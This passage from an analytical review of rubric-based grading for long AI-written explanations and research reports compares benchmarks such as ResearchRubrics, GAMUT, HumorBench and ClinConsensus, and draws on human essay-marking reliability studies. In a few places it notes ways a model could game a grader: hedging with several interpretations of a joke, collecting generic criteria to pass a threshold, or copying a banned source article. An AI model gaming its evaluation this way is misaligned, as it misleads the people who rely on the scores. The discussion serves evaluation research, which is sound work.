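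A percentage of this kind also depends on the grader and the choice of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) had two models apply the same expert-written rubrics to reports on AI research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's system 62.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it 77.1%. Both graders ranked Gemini's system first, but its lead was statistically significant only with Claude as the grader. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, changed the criteria. When its developers kept only those that passed a test of consensus, which removed many easy points, the pass rate of the leading system, Kimi, fell from 69.95% to 58.58%, and Perplexity's fell from 44.32% to 22.23%. Any single score is therefore hard to read as the distance between a system and a human expert.

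Sharma and colleagues say that implicit reasoning and synthesis together caused 45% to 50% of the failures in ResearchRubrics. But in their chart, implicit criteria alone appear to account for 45% to 49%, and synthesis for about 25% to 29%. The chart's shares don't add up to 100% because the team averaged each one only over the tasks that had criteria of that kind.

The result is also less striking because implicit requirements make up 39.4% of all criteria, so they would account for a large share of the failures even if systems failed every kind of criterion equally often. And if an answer leaves out the cost of a treatment, the system may have overlooked it rather than reasoned badly.

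Scores fell by only about 3 to 6 percentage points from shallow prompts to deep ones, although the paper's strongest claim about depth is that performance "collapses" on prompts with more than four steps of reasoning. Gemini fell from 71.9% to 66.1%, OpenAI's system from 69.1% to 64.9%, and Perplexity from 59.3% to 55.9%. For Gemini and OpenAI's system, the drop from narrow to broad prompts was slightly larger. Only 19 prompts were shallow, so differences of a few points could come from the particular questions. Even a reliable drop would show only that the systems met fewer criteria on deep prompts, and the criteria they missed could be about facts.

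### Checking the model grader

Nine people judged the 303 reports against the criteria, and Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.76, which the team puts at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

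Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell answers apart. It probably does add ambiguity, but their comparison exaggerates the effect. They got the two-verdict results by counting "partly" as "not", which removed any disagreement between those verdicts. Random guessing would also score lower with three verdicts, averaging 0.33 instead of 0.5 if the verdicts are equally common. Partial credit does help tell answers apart, because it separates an explanation that gives part of the mechanism from one that never mentions it. The agreement figures can't show whether that benefit is worth the extra noise.

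The "partly satisfied" category, which made agreement worse, matters more for grading depth. Under the grader's instructions, an answer partly satisfies a criterion if some elements are "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects", but the instructions don't define depth. So when an answer mentions a cause but barely explains it, the grader has to apply its own idea of depth. After adjusting for how common each kind of criterion was, the team found slightly more disagreement on synthesis and references than on the other kinds.

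The wording of the criteria also mattered. Most of the experts' criteria included short examples in brackets. When the team removed these, agreement with people fell by 0.01 to 0.03 with two verdicts and by about 0.03 with three. The examples help clarify vague phrases. According to the grader's instructions, these lists aren't exhaustive, so an answer can satisfy a criterion with a good example that the experts didn't list.

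Longer criteria gave much worse results. The team had a model rewrite each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with extra facts, definitions and examples. With two verdicts, macro-F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is close to guessing if the verdicts are equally common. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion can't replace experts. A simpler explanation is that this prompt changed what the criteria required. The team told the model to add "any information that may be missing", so a report could meet the original criterion and fail several of the added requirements.

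More detail in a rubric can help when it tells the grader how to decide. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) used a model to rate questions for students and found that the model misread the criterion for depth. After the paper rewrote the criterion to give each level key characteristics, examples and an explicit decision rule, the model's ratings moved closer to people's. The test used questions rather than explanations, but it suggests that a rubric should explain how to choose between two verdicts instead of listing more things to look for.

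Poor agreement can come from the rubric as easily as from the grader. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tries to separate these two causes by measuring the rubric's text directly. The study planted one known defect at a time in expert-written rubrics and could identify the defect from the measurements alone. However, a real rubric may have several overlapping defects.

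### Longer reports and higher scores

Longer reports scored somewhat higher in ResearchRubrics. With partial credit, the correlation between length and score was 0.28 for Gemini, 0.25 for OpenAI's system and 0.17 for Perplexity, though the Perplexity result could easily be chance. These correlations are weak. Even for Gemini, length would account for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Perplexity had the lowest score and by far the shortest reports, which averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 6,300 for OpenAI's system and 7,500 for Gemini.

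One explanation is that a longer report has room to satisfy more criteria. Another is that the grader scores long reports more leniently, even when it judges one criterion at a time. Sharma and colleagues favour the first but say their data can't rule out the second. The topic might also matter, because each system wrote one report per prompt, and a topic with plenty of good sources could lead to a report that is both longer and better. Only controlled experiments that change the length of an answer but keep its information the same can separate these possibilities.

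If the first explanation is right, the rubric is a poor measure of depth even when the grader applies it correctly. A rubric with 26 criteria, mostly about what an answer should include, gives higher scores to answers that include more.

### Criteria from published articles

Benchmark developers can start from an existing answer instead of asking people to imagine a good one. For *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) started with 132 open-access articles and reports by experts. They wrote a task for each source and took the criteria from the source's findings. Each of the 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, gets a yes-or-no verdict.

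A language model first extracts the task and the criteria from the article. The developers then grade the article against those criteria. If the article passes fewer than 90% of either the recall criteria or the analysis criteria, the model has probably made something up and has to start again. People then remove redundant and confusing criteria. Finally, specialists check that each remaining criterion is essential to the task. This check took more than 400 hours, or about three hours per task, far less than for ResearchRubrics, though the articles had already taken weeks or months to write.

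Li and colleagues criticise ResearchRubrics for relying too much on what the grader happens to know. Their own criteria differ mainly in wording. One of their examples concerns small cities that lose workers. Given a criterion such as "gave reasons for labor loss", a grader who didn't know the subject would accept any reason, including a false one. Their version requires the answer to attribute the loss to a mismatch in the kinds of jobs available, so the grader only has to check whether the answer contains that claim.

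They also keep coverage and analysis apart, giving separate scores for information recall, analysis and presentation. By contrast, *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built from requests to Perplexity's system, puts breadth, depth and completeness into one dimension. The separation changes which system looks best:

| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 |
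| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came third overall but had the best analysis score of the eight systems. This result is relevant to depth but is not visible in the total score. The high presentation scores also show that a report can look professional while missing most of the expected information.

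The highest total in Li and colleagues' own test was 45.40%. The highest score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, which uses a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks, is 56.1%.

The systems in the table did better on analysis than on recall, even though conclusions are supposed to rest on facts. This may be because a system can reach a general conclusion from other evidence, or guess it, while an exact figure is either in the report or not. A yes-or-no criterion about a conclusion doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Li and colleagues' experts required every analysis criterion to involve reasoning rather than looking up a fact, but an answer can still state the right conclusion without the steps.

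A system could also find the source article and copy its conclusions. The developers told the systems not to open these articles, and deducted points when a report cited one and got the answer from it. They admit that prompt instructions can't fully prevent this.

The check of the grader was encouraging but small. On ten reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people's verdicts 91.75% of the time, and GPT-5 matched them 88.36% of the time. These figures measure raw agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the macro-F1 figures for ResearchRubrics. Narrow criteria are easier to grade, but they may leave out parts of an explanation that people find harder to agree on.

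Criteria from the literature can also be of doubtful value. *ResearchQA* (2025) took criteria from survey articles in 75 fields and asked experts how ignoring them would affect an answer. The experts thought this would make the answer worse in 69% to 74% of cases. In the rest, a system would earn points for material the answer didn't need.

### Matching an answer with a reference

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines a rubric with a reference answer. It has 1,050 examples from 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit, making a diagnosis, and explaining how to produce a material. All examples of a task share a rubric. The items in the lawsuit rubric include the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wants.

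The CLEAR grading method has two steps. First, a model extracts what the answer and the expert's reference each contain on every item. A second model then compares the two extracts item by item and checks whether each contains the content of the other. Precision is the share of items for which the reference extract contains everything in the answer extract. Recall is the share for which the answer extract contains everything in the reference extract. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

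The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of 26.8%, even though the models addressed more than 67% of the items. Ruan and colleagues warn that such answers can mislead people because they look complete. For reports on companies' environmental and social records, the models that covered more items tended to have lower F1 scores. The models are old and their scores are out of date, but the results show why a grader shouldn't count an item just because the answer mentions it.

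Errors don't account for all of the difference between 67% and 26.8%, however. Suppose the reference says that drinking water prevents kidney stones by diluting the urine, and an answer correctly adds that dilution keeps the urine from becoming supersaturated. The answer passes on recall because it includes everything in the reference, but fails on precision because the reference doesn't mention supersaturation. If the grader applies the definition literally, this deeper explanation gets a lower score than one that includes only what the expert wrote.

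Ruan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89 between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as graders on four tasks. This agreement doesn't show that experts would give the same scores, because two models that apply the containment rule literally would agree about the kidney stone answer.

### When an answer has an insight that the rubric lacks

A general objection to rubrics is that they give no credit for good ideas their writers didn't foresee. The kidney stone example is a mild case of this.

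Someone could answer the boiling question correctly without mentioning how hard the vapour pushes. They could explain that water becomes a gas when the gain in entropy (roughly, the number of ways its molecules can be arranged) makes up for the energy needed to separate them. At low pressure the gas spreads out more and gains more entropy, so water boils at a lower temperature. This explanation is at least as deep as the expected mechanism, but a grader who followed the invented rubric strictly would still withhold the 5 points.

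*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, gives the objection a mathematical form. It cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the rubric's scores. The survey treats this as a basic limit that better design can't remove. But the proof shows only that such a standard exists, not that it resembles what any reader values. The survey also argues that a fixed rubric becomes less suitable as tasks become more varied, but this is mainly a reason to write a separate rubric for each question, as Sharma and colleagues did.

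The survey's other point is more worrying in practice. Rubrics separate bad answers from average ones well, but they become less informative near the top, where most answers meet most of the criteria. The best systems missed a third of the points in ResearchRubrics, so the criteria could still distinguish between them, and an occasional unexpected insight probably didn't affect the ranking much. Such insights could matter more as systems meet more of the criteria.

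One response is to write more open criteria. "Gives a correct mechanism that links air pressure to boiling" would allow explanations based on either vapour pressure or entropy. But a grader who can't tell whether a mechanism is correct might accept the story about oxygen. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, but their solution gives a system credit for the source article's explanation and not for a better one. Open criteria make more sense when the grader knows the subject well, and narrow ones when it doesn't. Model graders now know far more than they did in 2025, so the case for open criteria has probably become stronger, at least for well-understood subjects.

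*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, offers a second reply. It recommends treating an expert's marking sheet as a reference rather than the only right answer. When an answer departs from the sheet, someone should work out what kind of departure it is before deciding whether to count it as an error. This would keep the entropy answer from being marked wrong, but an expert would have to review each unusual answer. The review adds that criteria fixed in advance may be unable to capture some qualities of legal writing, such as judgment and persuasiveness.

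Developers can also revise the rubric after seeing the answers. In *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), a model groups answers by quality, looks for what separates the better groups from the worse, and adds at most five criteria for differences the rubric doesn't already cover. If one answer explained boiling through entropy and the model recognised its value, the next version of the rubric could reward that explanation.

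However, the model has to sort the answers before it has the new criteria. If it puts long answers in the top group because they are long, it may write criteria that favour long answers. A person could sort them instead, at greater cost. The developers would also have to regrade all the earlier answers, since scores under the old and new rubrics are not comparable.

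## Rubrics that separate essential points from extra facts

In a flat rubric, where every criterion counts toward the same total, extra facts can make up for a missing mechanism unless the writer chooses the weights well. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes two travel plans that each meet criteria the other fails. One set of weights puts plan A ahead by 0.70 to 0.30, and another puts it behind by the same margin. When a rubric didn't settle such conflicts, models that graded without a reasoning step applied their own majority rule. Such a rule favours the answer that meets more criteria, which will often be a list of facts.

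Benchmark developers have tried to prevent this by sorting criteria into tiers, by keeping only the essential points, and by giving no credit to answers that meet too few criteria.

### GAMUT: a structure turned into a checklist

Chen and colleagues built GAMUT at Meta AI to measure how much of a complete answer a model supplies. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. They argue that a flat list misdescribes most good answers. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, for example, two answers that name different dishes can be equally good. To keep the consistency of pass-or-fail grading as well, they give each question two rubrics. The "meta-rubric" describes a good answer as a structure, and fixed rules convert it into a checklist:

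| Part of the meta-rubric | What a good answer needs | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | That fact | One |
| Strict list | Every item | One per item |
| Flexible list | Enough items from a pool | One or two for a minimum number, plus extra credit for more |
| Process | Steps in the right order | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | A link between things | One for the related thing and one per aspect of the link |
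| Meta-insight | A pattern across a list or process | One |

Each part also has a level of importance. A correct answer must contain the "Answer-Critical" points, while "Valuable" points improve it and "Context" points give helpful background.

One of the questions shows jollof rice, a West African dish, and asks what it is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Naming the dish is a single fact, so it becomes one Answer-Critical check. The supporting ingredients form a flexible list that is also Answer-Critical. Suppose the list contains thyme, curry powder, bay leaves, ginger and garlic, and the minimum is two. The rules produce an Answer-Critical check, "mention at least two of the following", that names all five. They also produce a separate check for each ingredient, one level lower, at Valuable. An answer that mentions thyme and ginger passes the Answer-Critical check and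 two of the Valuable ones. Adding smoked paprika doesn't affect the score, since it isn't on the list. For lists of more than seven items, the rules replace the individual checks with a few checks with higher minimums, so that a long list doesn't add too many checks to the rubric.

The cooking method is a process, so each required step becomes an Answer-Critical check and each optional step a Valuable one. Another Answer-Critical check covers the order of the required steps, and another Valuable check covers the order of all the steps. An answer passes an order check if the steps it mentions are in the right sequence, however many it leaves out. It doesn't have to say why one step comes before another. The jollof rubric also has a meta-insight about the supporting ingredients, which becomes a single Valuable check.

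Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the meta-rubrics and applied the rules, and annotators then edited the checklists directly, so the conversion is not purely mechanical.

### What the tiers prevent

Although Chen and colleagues call the checks binary, the grader chooses among four verdicts: met, partly met, missing and contradicted. The score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order. Suppose a tier has five checks, and an answer meets three, partly meets one and contradicts one. It scores (3 + 0.5 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.25. If it had left the last point out, it would have scored 3.5 / 5, or 0.70, and if it had got the point right, 0.90. A model in this position should guess only if it has at least a 69% chance of being right.

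The final score is 0.6 times the Answer-Critical score, plus 0.3 times the Valuable score, plus 0.1 times the Context score. This improves on a flat rubric because each weight applies to a whole tier, so twenty Context checks count for no more in total than two.

Extra facts can still make up for a missing essential one. The average rubric has 5.9 Answer-Critical checks, worth about 10 percentage points each, and 5.8 Valuable checks, worth about 5 each, so passing two Valuable checks makes up for failing one Answer-Critical check. Yet the instructions for writing the rubrics define an Answer-Critical point as one whose absence makes the answer "effectively wrong or incomplete".

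The weights also have no effect within a tier, so in the jollof rubric the meta-insight counts the same as a single ingredient. If the Valuable tier contained only the five invented ingredients and the meta-insight, an answer that names all five ingredients but misses the pattern would score 5/6, while one that names two ingredients and states the pattern would score 3/6.

Chen and colleagues say a flat rubric would be wrong for the 98% of their questions that have at least one part more complex than a single fact. That figure overstates the case against flat rubrics because it includes strict lists, which become one check per item, as in a flat rubric. Flexible lists, which a flat rubric does handle badly, occur in 86% of the questions. Processes occur in 17%, meta-insights in 13% and relationships in only 6%. Most of the structure in GAMUT therefore concerns how many items an answer should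 name, which makes it a better measure of coverage than of depth. Chen and colleagues describe their target as factual completeness and don't claim to measure depth.

### GAMUT's scores and graders

The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 11B, scored 5.1%. When the team rewrote the questions to name the subject of the photograph, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%, so a good part of the shortfall came from failing to recognise the subject. Models lost more by leaving things out than by getting them wrong. Gemini, for example, missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%.

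Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main grader. To test whether this affected the results, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL 235B grade all the answers again. Claude ranked the 14 models in the same order as Gemini, with scores within 1.8 points of Gemini's, and gave Gemini's own answers the same 58.7%. Qwen's scores were 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini's, and a few adjacent models swapped places in its ranking.

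This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when grading them. But the rubrics could still have given it an advantage, because Gemini drafted them after its own web searches. If Gemini tends to select certain facts when it researches a dish, it may select the same ones when it answers a question about the dish, and any fair grader would then give it the points. People revised the drafts, which should have reduced the problem. Even so, Gemini models took the top three places on the text-only questions, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 66.2% to 59.9%. Broader knowledge or fuller answers could also explain these results. Rubrics drafted by another company's model would help to separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues also don't report any comparison between the model graders' verdicts and people's.

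### HumorBench: only the points that make the joke work

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) leaves extra facts out of the rubric altogether. Its benchmark, HumorBench, has about 300 captioned cartoons from the New Yorker's caption contest and the website Cartoonstock. A model reads a description of the cartoon and explains the joke in under 200 words. The grader then checks for one to three "elements" that any correct explanation must include.

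In one cartoon, a shark with a person standing on its back asks another shark, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" The essential point is that the sharks see the person as groceries. An explanation could describe the sharks, the person and the tone of domestic complaint at length and still score zero if it missed this point. Only 40% of the models tested made the connection.

A rubric for the boiling question might have two elements: water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure, and air pressure is lower in the mountains. The explanation that gives the mechanism would score 2 out of 2. The list of facts would score 1 because it mentions the lower air pressure, and adding sentences about pasta would not raise its score. However, an equally good explanation based on entropy would fail the element about vapour. The method suits jokes unusually well because a caption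 often depends on one particular connection.

Narad and colleagues started with 655 elements. They had the model grader, GPT-4o, judge sample explanations ten times each, and rewrote or removed elements on which its judgments varied too much. This left 499. A former chief cartoon editor of the New Yorker reviewed 30 of them and found them all fair. The filter makes grading more repeatable, but it may have removed subtle elements that people could have judged well.

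The team then compared GPT-4o's grades with 300 human judgments and found 92% agreement. GPT-4o passed 14.79% of the cases that people had failed, and failed 6.51% of those that people had passed. Narad and colleagues conclude that the grader is lenient and that HumorBench scores are upper bounds.

The error rates don't support that conclusion for strong models. People had passed most of the explanations, so the percentages amount to about 8 wrong passes and 16 wrong fails, and the grader gave this sample slightly too few points overall. If the error rates stay the same, the grader inflates a model's score only when the model gets fewer than about 69% of the elements right. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, scored 87.5% on the full set, so its true score was probably a little higher. Its score of 59.85% on the 100 hardest elements is probably a little too high. These results are old,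 and the leaderboard on the project's page, *Humor Bench* (2025), dates from July 2025.

A model can also exploit a short rubric by offering several interpretations of the joke. The grader is told not to penalise extra details, so an answer with one correct guess among three might pass. The word limit restricts this, but some models exceeded it, and the team kept up to 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) of each answer. For two models, the graded text included their working, with ideas they tried and rejected. Both scored higher than the models they were built from. Narad and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, but some of the gain could have come from the grader finding the right idea among the rejected ones.

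### ClinConsensus: no credit below a threshold

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, kept long rubrics but changed how the points add up. Doctors in China wrote 2,500 clinical cases, each with 30 pass-or-fail criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets fewer than 10 gets nothing. From 10 upwards, it gets the number of criteria met minus 9, divided by 21:

| Criteria met | Additive score | Threshold score |
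|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The minimum is meant to stop answers from earning credit for a few scattered points. HealthBench, another medical benchmark, adds up weighted points with no such minimum.

To set the threshold, the team asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases and had other doctors grade the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the team rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' answers would score zero. The 11 models in the main test met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, even though their grader was stricter, compared with 34% for the doctors. Doctors probably leave out much that they consider obvious. The threshold therefore reflects how much doctors tend to write down, and Zheng and colleagues say it isn't a universal standard of clinical safety.

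Their main finding is that scores fell by 19 to 22 percentage points when they applied the threshold. GPT-5.2, the best model, fell from 52.1% to 32.9%. They take this as a sign that many answers collect isolated points without covering enough of the case. But the formula would produce a gap of this size even if every answer passed the threshold. If GPT-5.2 had met exactly 52.1% of the criteria on every case, its threshold score would have been about 31.6%, slightly below its actual score. Better evidence that answers collect isolated points is that about 9% of all answers met 8 or 9 criteria, narrowly missing the threshold. Most of the criteria those answers missed were specific to the patient.

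The threshold didn't change the ranking of the models, but it made their scores more sensitive to the grader. On one set of answers, the main grader, GPT-5.1, judged 36.9% of criteria met, while two groups of doctors judged 51.0% and 54.3% met. Suppose doctors give an answer 15 of the 30 points and a stricter grader gives it 11. Its additive score falls by about a quarter, from 50% to 37%, while its threshold score falls by two-thirds, from 29% to 10%.

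### A threshold doesn't protect the essential point

Zheng and colleagues say that an answer can't use generic points to make up for missing the substance of a case, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. In about half of the cases, an answer could reach the 10-point threshold from generic criteria alone, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers. Only about 1% of passing answers from the models tested did so, but a model trained to raise its score might do it more often.

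No single criterion is compulsory. In one case, a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure has chest pain at night and is sweating. One criterion is that the answer treats this as an emergency, but an answer that missed it and met the other 29 would still score 95%. Zheng and colleagues leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

To compare these methods, suppose a rubric for the boiling question contains the mechanism and nine facts about altitude and cooking. A short answer gives the mechanism and three facts, and a long answer gives eight facts but no mechanism. In the version with GAMUT's weights, the mechanism is Answer-Critical, five facts are Valuable and four are Context. The short answer's three facts are all Valuable.

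| Scoring method | Short answer with the mechanism | Long answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| One point per criterion | 40% | 80% |
| No credit below four criteria | 14% | 71% |
| GAMUT's tiers | 78% | 38% |
| Essential point only, as in HumorBench | 100% | 0% |
| One point per criterion, but zero without the mechanism | 40% | 0% |

The threshold makes matters worse here because it counts how many criteria are met, regardless of which ones. Both answers pass it, the short one only barely. GAMUT's tiers rank the right answer first, but their advantage depends on the grader giving a clear yes or no on the mechanism. If the long answer added "low pressure makes boiling easier" and the grader marked the mechanism as partly met, its score would rise to about 68%.

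The last row of the table uses a gate, a criterion that an answer must pass before other points count. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) builds rubrics with such rules. A language model judges the individual criteria, and a fixed program then applies the gates and adds up the points, so the grader can't let eight facts make up for a missing cause. But one wrong verdict at the gate can remove the whole score. With an error rate like that of HumorBench's grader, this would happen to about one good explanation in fifteen.

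*Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, uses a milder safeguard. For each proposed criterion, it tests whether an answer could satisfy it and still be wrong about the central question. If so, it drops the criterion or gives it a minor weight. "Food takes longer to cook" would get a minor weight at most, because someone who blamed the lack of oxygen could also write it. Several minor criteria could still together outweigh the mechanism, so this works best with short rubrics or a limit on the combined weight of minor criteria.

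### An insight or one more sentence

GAMUT's meta-insights try to reward answers that show how their facts fit together. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dish that cooks make with various red meats. The meats form a flexible list, and the meta-insight is that the dish essentially always contains some red meat. Checking for meta-insights captures this kind of pattern, which rubrics that only list facts miss.

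However, the rubric captures this by looking for a statement. The instructions for writing checks forbid "explain", "describe" and "discuss" as too subjective, and require verbs such as "state", "identify" and "mention". An answer that builds up to the pattern through its examples gets the same point as one that adds it in a final sentence. The red-meat pattern is also a summary that doesn't explain why the dish needs red meat.

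Relationship checks come closer to testing causes. In GAMUT, the rubric for a question about a Tang sancai figure, a type of Chinese glazed pottery, links the lead in the glaze to the way the glaze runs during firing. But a check can test for a link without testing the reason for it. Suppose a rubric for the boiling question includes "State that lower air pressure lowers the boiling temperature." An answer could pass by writing, "Lower air pressure lowers the boiling temperature because thin air contains less oxygen." GAMUT penalises answers for contradicting its checks, so it wouldn't penalise the false reason unless another check covered the true one.

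Rubric writers can add a check for every step in the mechanism. This makes it harder to pass with one vague or lucky sentence, but a model that has memorised a textbook paragraph will still pass every check. A correct statement is better evidence of understanding when the model had to work it out. HumorBench has some advantage here because a description of two sharks doesn't reveal what the groceries are. Its scores correlated at 0.94 with those on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, when Narad and colleagues left out models trained for the puzzles. That comparison covered only a handful of models, and stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so it is weak evidence that the jokes require reasoning. Some of the captions and their explanations may also have been in the models' training data.

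A bare statement of the link can be useful to the reader whether or not the model understood it. The reader can use it to predict what happens to the pan in the pressurised hut, but needs the mechanism to work out that alcohol should behave the same way.

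## How far human graders agree with one another

Human judgments are the usual standard for evaluating model graders, so it matters how consistent those judgments are. Exam researchers have studied this consistency for decades, because students' essays, like long explanations, can be good in very different ways.

### Essay marking

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades.

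With so many readers, a few unusual grades are enough to spread the results across the whole scale. The median correlation between two readers is a better measure of agreement, and it was still very low, at 0.31. But Diederich and colleagues deliberately left the grading uncontrolled because they wanted to find out how people's standards differ. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the tastes of individual readers. They also found substantial agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. Sharing a profession made little difference, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

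Trained examiners agree more closely. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a study for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin tested two ways of judging answers to three history exam questions. In one exercise, examiners used an ordinary mark scheme. In the other, 12 to 15 examiners per question ranked the answers after a day of training. To guide them, they had a diagram of what a good answer contains and six or seven "anchor" answers, which the principal examiner had chosen to show different levels of quality.

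The average correlation between two examiners was 0.53 for marking and 0.52 for ranking, so the anchors gave no visible advantage over a mark scheme. They may still have helped, because most of the people who ranked the answers had never marked that exam paper. Even with the anchors, the correlation for some pairs of examiners was as low as 0.15. The questions were also some of the hardest to mark consistently, whereas the correlation on essay questions without historical sources was typically around 0.7.

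Exam boards also monitor examiners while they work. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes how boards mix "seeds" into each examiner's workload, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked and that the examiner can't tell from the rest. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior marks may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million such checks, nearly all from 2017, to estimate the probability that a student receives the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would give. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification.

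Even with training and constant checks, the chance of getting the exact grade in the least consistent subject was close to 50%, but large errors were rare. Some of those errors may have been reasonable marks. Rhead and colleagues note that an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, while the boards' systems record only one.

Some exam boards have two examiners mark a sample of long answers independently. Under one system, the second marker is always a senior examiner, whose mark stands. This settles the grade but doesn't show whether the two examiners agree. There is some evidence for preferring the senior mark. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 English essays that 17 examiners and a principal examiner had all marked. The principal examiner's marks predicted students' results in related assessments better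 than the average of two ordinary markers did, but not as well as the average of all 17.

Using more markers also makes scores more reliable. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) simplified a mark scheme so that examiners chose only a level, not an exact mark within it. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in scores that came from the essays rather than the markers, was 0.63 with one marker, 0.78 with two and 0.90 with five. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a preference that most markers share.

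### Whether comparing is steadier than scoring

Reliability figures for pairwise comparison are often much higher than those for marking. In the history study, the ranking from 23 to 27 comparisons per answer had a reliability of about 0.88, compared with 0.53 for marking, but the first figure describes the pooled judgment of a whole team and the second describes two individual examiners. When Walland and Benton used only four comparisons per essay, reliability was 0.38.

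Benton and Gallacher separated the effect of comparing essays from the effect of collecting more judgments. For each pair of essays that a judge had compared in a real exercise, they looked up which one a particular marker had scored higher and counted it as the winner. They analysed these artificial comparisons with the same statistics as the real ones. Both sets predicted students' other English results about equally well.

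Comparison did well on these essays because many people judged each essay and the statistics corrected for severe and lenient judges; the act of comparing added little. This makes it less likely that comparison alone produced the wide gap between pairwise choices and rubrics in JudgmentBench, the test on legal answers. Those particular rubrics may have been much of the problem.

Comparing essays in pairs took longer than marking them individually. Judging a pair took 3.5 minutes, while marking one essay took about 7, but each essay had to appear in more than 13 comparisons. Since each comparison covered two essays, this came to about 23.5 minutes per essay. Marking each essay twice took about 14 minutes and predicted other results about as well.

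Walland and Benton also had examiners rank essays in small packs. This method had the highest reliability, 0.92, but its results correlated at only 0.64 with students' marks on a very similar essay. Five level-only marks had a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.73. Part of the difference came from the sample of essays used for the packs, which ordinary marks also predicted less well. Another part may come from the analysis, which inflates reliability by treating one ranking as many separate comparisons. A benchmark that reports a reliability of 0.9 for its human rankings could have the same problem.

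### Experts judging model explanations

Xu and colleagues ran the founding study of expert grading for model explanations. They recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology or history. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, and 13 qualified and wanted to continue.

The experts judged pairs of answers to 140 questions from Reddit. In 75 pairs, a person had written one answer and GPT-3 the other. In the remaining 65, people had written both. For each pair, an expert picked the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph of reasons. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question and produced 260 judgments.

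The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to the human answers 61.8% of the time, although GPT-3 was far weaker than any model in use now and its answers averaged only 93 words. The rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24.4% in history, where the human answers were much longer.

Agreement was moderate. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. The other three fields had only one expert each, so agreement could not be measured. Each kappa comes from 20 questions. Physics and economics had two experts each, and if they chose the two answers about equally often, their kappas correspond to agreeing on 15 and 14 questions. The difference between physics and economics could therefore come from a single question.

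Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' written reasons with 50 from crowdworkers who had graded answers from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

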